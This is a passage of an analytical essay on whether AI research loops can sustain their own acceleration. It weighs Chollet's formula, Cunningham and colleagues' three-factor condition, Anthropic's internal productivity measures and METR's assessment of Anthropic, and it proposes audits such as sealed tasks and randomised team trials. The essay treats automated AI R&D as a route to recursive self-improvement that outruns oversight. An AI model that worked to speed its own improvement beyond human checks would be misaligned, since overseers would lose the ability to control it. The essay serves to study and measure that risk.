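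A developer can reply that it is reasonable to use computing to gain general learning ability. Suppose a loop uses as much computing as 3,000 practice attempts and saves 30 attempts on each later task. After 100 tasks it has saved as much computing as it used, and each further task adds a net saving. This argument works only if the savings extend to tasks unlike those in training, and if the loop achieves them with less computing than other methods would. To check the second condition, researchers could use the same amount of computing for ordinary pretraining and test that model on the same new tasks.

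### Priors that nobody can measure

Chollet's formula requires a measure of prior knowledge, and nobody has one for a trained neural network. He also admits that the line between knowledge and learning ability is partly subjective. For example, the brain's navigation system could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised way of learning about it.

This is a particular problem for loops, because what a loop learns in one round becomes prior knowledge in the next. In the earlier example, the system had P = 0.2, E = 0.3 and GD = 0.5, and scored 1. Suppose that after many rounds it starts with half of the solution (P = 0.5), needs only a third as much experience (E = 0.1), and has 400 bits left to generalise (GD = 0.4). Its score falls to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. By the formula, the loop has made the system less intelligent, although it now learns the task from far less experience.

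That verdict is reasonable if the new knowledge came from people, who could have supplied it without a loop, but it seems too harsh if the system worked everything out for itself. Chollet's set-up treats each task separately and starts the system from the same state for each one, though he says the set-up could extend to lifelong learning.

The before-and-after test doesn't require measuring priors, but it can't fully distinguish a system that knows more from one that learns better. The best available remedy is to use tasks where the loop's accumulated knowledge should help little, and to report how each copy performs before any practice. If both copies start at the same level and the later one still learns in fewer attempts, extra knowledge about the task is a less likely explanation.

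### Slow learners that never stop

A system may also improve without limit while learning slowly, like the agent in the endless row of switches. Human science may be another example. The economists Bloom and colleagues, cited by Sunehag, found that research productivity has declined across many industries while research effort has risen. Those industries have continued to progress.

This objection is correct, so a loop can escape the plateau without getting any better at learning. But it can't escape if the number of attempts needed to learn a skill rises too fast. Suppose a loop can make 1,000 attempts per round and a new skill takes 40, so it learns 25 skills in the first round. If each new skill keeps taking 40 attempts, the loop learns 25 in every round for as long as there are skills to learn. If the attempts needed per skill rise by 40 each round (40, 80, 120 and so on), the total number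 of skills grows logarithmically, which is slow but has no limit. If they rise by 10% each round, the total never exceeds 275 skills, however long the loop runs.

AM's decline looks similar in these terms. It created an average of 1.6 concepts for each good one when 62.5% of its new concepts were good, and more than 10 when that rate fell below 10%. Anyone who had tracked this ratio would have seen the plateau coming while the total number of good concepts was still rising.

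A larger budget can hide such a rise for a while, so developers should report how much experience each new skill took as well as the number of skills. The comparison is fair only if the later skills are about as hard as the earlier ones. Having the system learn the same sealed tasks every few rounds, with its memory of earlier attempts removed, would keep the difficulty constant.

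## Evidence from companies that use models to build models

People built each of the models behind the rising ARC-AGI-3 scores, with help from earlier models. At OpenAI and at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, models now write much of the code and run many of the experiments used to develop the next model. This is the largest learned loop now running, and people still make many of the decisions in it.

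This loop would have escaped the plateau if AI caused a lasting speed-up in progress that growth in staff and computing power couldn't explain, and if each improvement in the models made the next one come sooner. Better models alone wouldn't show this, because staff and computing power grow every year, and more of both would produce better models without any loop.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

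*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. It defines this as a state in which AI systems can speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

Full automation would not guarantee an escape from the plateau. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. But if each new idea is harder to find than the last, progress could slow even at a company with no human researchers.

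Their loop has three links. Better models add to research effort, which combines the work of staff, AI agents and experiments. More research effort produces better algorithms, meaning ones that need less compute to reach the same capability. Better algorithms then produce better models. Acceleration sustains itself if

(research gain from better models) × (return to research) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

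Each factor is the percentage change in one link for each 1 percent change in the link before it. Suppose the factors multiply to 0.5 and a company hires many more researchers. Their work improves the algorithms and so the models, which then add half as much research effort as the hiring did. The next round adds a quarter as much, then an eighth, and the total increase approaches twice the original one. If the product is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and progress keeps speeding up with no further hiring.

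### An estimate of where the loop stands

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate two of the three factors. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds some 6.5 points to the score.

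The remaining factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured this properly, but Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true product is probably lower.

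By the same sum as before, a product of 0.56 would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would from the same growth in staff and compute alone. So AI could more than double the pace of a company's algorithmic progress while the loop was still well short of sustaining itself.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table uses three of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite, with everything else unchanged.

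| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (first stage of training, at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (the whole training process) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

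A loop may meet the condition only for a while. Suppose training a model takes two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times cheaper would cut the total from $100 million to $55 million, but even making it free would cut the total only to $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary gain a growth spurt. It is a clear case of relocated failure, because the limit moves to the process that AI can't improve.

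The acceleration could also be narrow. AI may get much better at optimising code, where a machine can check the result, while its progress on messier work does not speed up. A loop could then meet the condition and have little effect outside the company.

### The companies' own measures

Companies hold the best data on this loop, and Anthropic has published several measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

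The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence of speed. An engineer who has Claude write every line may take as long to describe a feature and check the result as another engineer takes to write it by hand. The volume of code is more useful evidence. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and where Cunningham also works, Thomas Kwa calculates what this implies. In the simplest version, researchers spend half their time coding, so output is multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, √8, or about 2.8. Other standard assumptions give between 2.3 and 2.9.

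But the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If Claude uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is fourfold and the formula gives 2. If it uses four times as many, the formula gives 1.4. There is also some reason to doubt the code's quality, because another study listed in METR's *Notes* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified and that passed the tests.

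Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Such a rapid rise suggests a real change in how people there work, but Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the ratings may share Claude's biases. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, points out that the same chart shows no cases of Claude completing the work autonomously.

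A share like this can also rise without Claude replacing any human work. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and Claude then starts leading 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, although people do the same work as before. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to weight the work by how much it contributed to the next model.

Anthropic also tests its models on fixed problems, such as making training code run faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the published results show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

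These tests have clearer outcomes than the 26%, but they cover the parts of research that are easiest to score. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. This resembles the division of labour in EURISKO's microchip work, where a person decided at what level the program should work.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

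Estimates of the loop's strength often rely on staff reports of their own productivity, which vary a lot. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated the effect.

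Experiments support their caution. In METR's trial in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, reported in February 2026, developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less. METR thinks AI probably did speed people up by late 2025, and that the later trial understates the effect because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were often missing from it. Both trials also predate the models that Anthropic's staff now use.

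Even an accurate survey would not measure the company's speed. Suppose a project takes four weeks of human work and six weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human work four times as fast, the project takes seven weeks instead of ten, an overall speed-up of about 1.4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) adds that people may use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

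METR's May 2026 review made similar criticisms of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. The review found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Official reports can also understate acceleration. METR later compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

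### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team worked for 11 weeks, studying Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and its figures on training compute and staffing. The team also looked at staff surveys and interviewed about 15 people at the company.

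METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before.

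| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR analysed the benchmarks in different ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, so it is higher than the one published with Haiku 5.5, and outsiders can't reproduce it from public scores.

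The 1.4 figure is a reason for caution. METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to a normal pace. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and performance on these may improve faster than on other tasks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which implies that algorithmic progress sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of Anthropic's progress. If compute kept contributing at the old rate, algorithms must have improved three times as fast for total progress to double.

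METR also estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. Across the range of plausible speed-ups, AI's contribution would be between about 0.24 and 1.6.

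An attribution like this is hard to check. Lenat gave EURISKO 40% of the credit for its tournament win, but he never ran the program without his own help. METR had far more data, and its staff did not have Lenat's kind of stake in the result. But METR had no comparison either, because nobody has run Anthropic for a year without AI.

Readers can't judge most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about some of them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up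 would help other companies go faster.

METR also reached its own conclusions, could say what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed, and doesn't accept payment for its work, although the companies do give it access to their models. Its overall estimate therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's surveys or the company's ratings of Claude's role, but less than a result that others could reproduce.

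### Has the speed-up started to feed on itself?

METR's result is good evidence for the first parts of the criterion. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, and the main cause is probably AI rather than faster growth in compute. The result is much weaker evidence that the speed-up is self-reinforcing.

A company that adopts a very good coding agent could double its pace once and then stay at that pace. A company with a self-sustaining loop might also double its pace in the first year, but would then keep accelerating. After one year, the two would look the same. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, a one-off boost to research can even fade, because the easier ideas run out sooner.

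Researchers would need to see how the pace changes over several generations of models to tell these cases apart. METR saw no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Until then, the number of people available to direct the models may limit how far the loop can go.

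### The dispute over how much stronger the loop must get

Before METR published its assessment, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expected rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but not a sudden explosion.

His evidence includes OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The company's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was also about 15 minutes, and the July figure was close to the average for the first seven months of 2026. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Mythos Preview had reached 80% on tasks of about three hours.

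The gap matters because research consists of many steps. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its 15-minute steps would complete 40 in a row, or ten hours of work, about once in 7,500 attempts. Real agents do better when they can notice and correct their mistakes. The flat trend may also understate improvement, since researchers probably give better models harder tasks, even when the tasks take people the same time.

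The table compares Naam's estimate with the formula from Cunningham and colleagues. It shows how much stronger the loop would have to be, depending on how much AI raised research productivity over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

| Rise in research productivity | Product of the three factors | Extra strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.11 | 9 times |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 5 times |
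| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 1.01 | None |

Naam's range corresponds to a rise of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. The fourfold rise that Anthropic's engineers reported would put the loop much closer to the threshold. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a single quantity that companies could measure.

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The polls don't show that the loop has reached the last row. METR considers them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The internal model is also newer than Opus 4.8, and if it scores higher on the index, the rise needed to reach the threshold would be larger.

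Others expect the loop to strengthen soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

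METR's central estimate is well above that forecast, which makes faster scenarios more plausible. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that the research gain per ECI point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain keeps rising, an average over the last two years will understate the current strength of the loop.

But a rising gain can stop rising. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible causes:

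- Researchers may run short of compute for experiments, so that better ideas wait in a queue.
- Some algorithmic improvements may work only when training runs also get bigger.
- Progress may depend on new data, which is harder to produce than code.
- AI agents may use up the easy optimisations quickly.
- Local opposition may delay new data centres. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

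Mowshowitz and Naam also rely on different evidence. A company's overall pace can double through assistance alone while its models still can't complete a day's research unaided. Neither finding shows whether the next model will bring a larger or smaller research gain than the last one did.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. However, METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

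### Which criteria this loop can be tested on

Several of the earlier criteria can't be applied to a whole company. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's last two years from the same starting point to test directly whether its progress is repeatable. Comparing it with other companies is a rough substitute, but the companies hire from the same pool of people and learn from one another's papers and products.

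Companies also cannot run a test without fresh external data, since they keep buying data and hiring people. They can, however, count these inputs and record who chose each research direction, as the account of inputs requires. If progress held steady while people made a smaller share of those choices, this would be evidence that the loop needed less outside help.

Outsiders can still audit the models by writing new tasks, sealing them before a model's training begins, and comparing successive models on them. The tasks should include some that are hard for a machine to score, because otherwise an acceleration limited to easily scored tasks would look like a broad one.

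Discoveries outside the companies are another possible check. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. A company can't raise the number of discoveries by training on a benchmark. But the number can rise because more people are looking, and a discovery may become public long after someone makes it.

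A matched budget is harder to check from outside, because only the companies know how much compute and staff time went into each model. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish three kinds of data: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders could use the first two to estimate the return to research, which they would need to check the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. However, those two are close to the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

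The most informative test would compare models inside a company, which could randomly assign 20 research teams to work with either its newest model or the previous one. Each team would get the same starting code, number of staff and compute for a month, and outside evaluators would then audit the models or algorithms the teams produced.

If the newest model scored 5 ECI points more than the previous one, it would have to make teams slightly more than twice as productive to meet the 15% threshold. A fairly small trial could detect a difference that large, provided that the teams' results don't vary too much. A gain of 9% per point would make teams only about 1.5 times as productive, which would be harder to detect, but the trial would still be far more informative than another survey. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain was growing.
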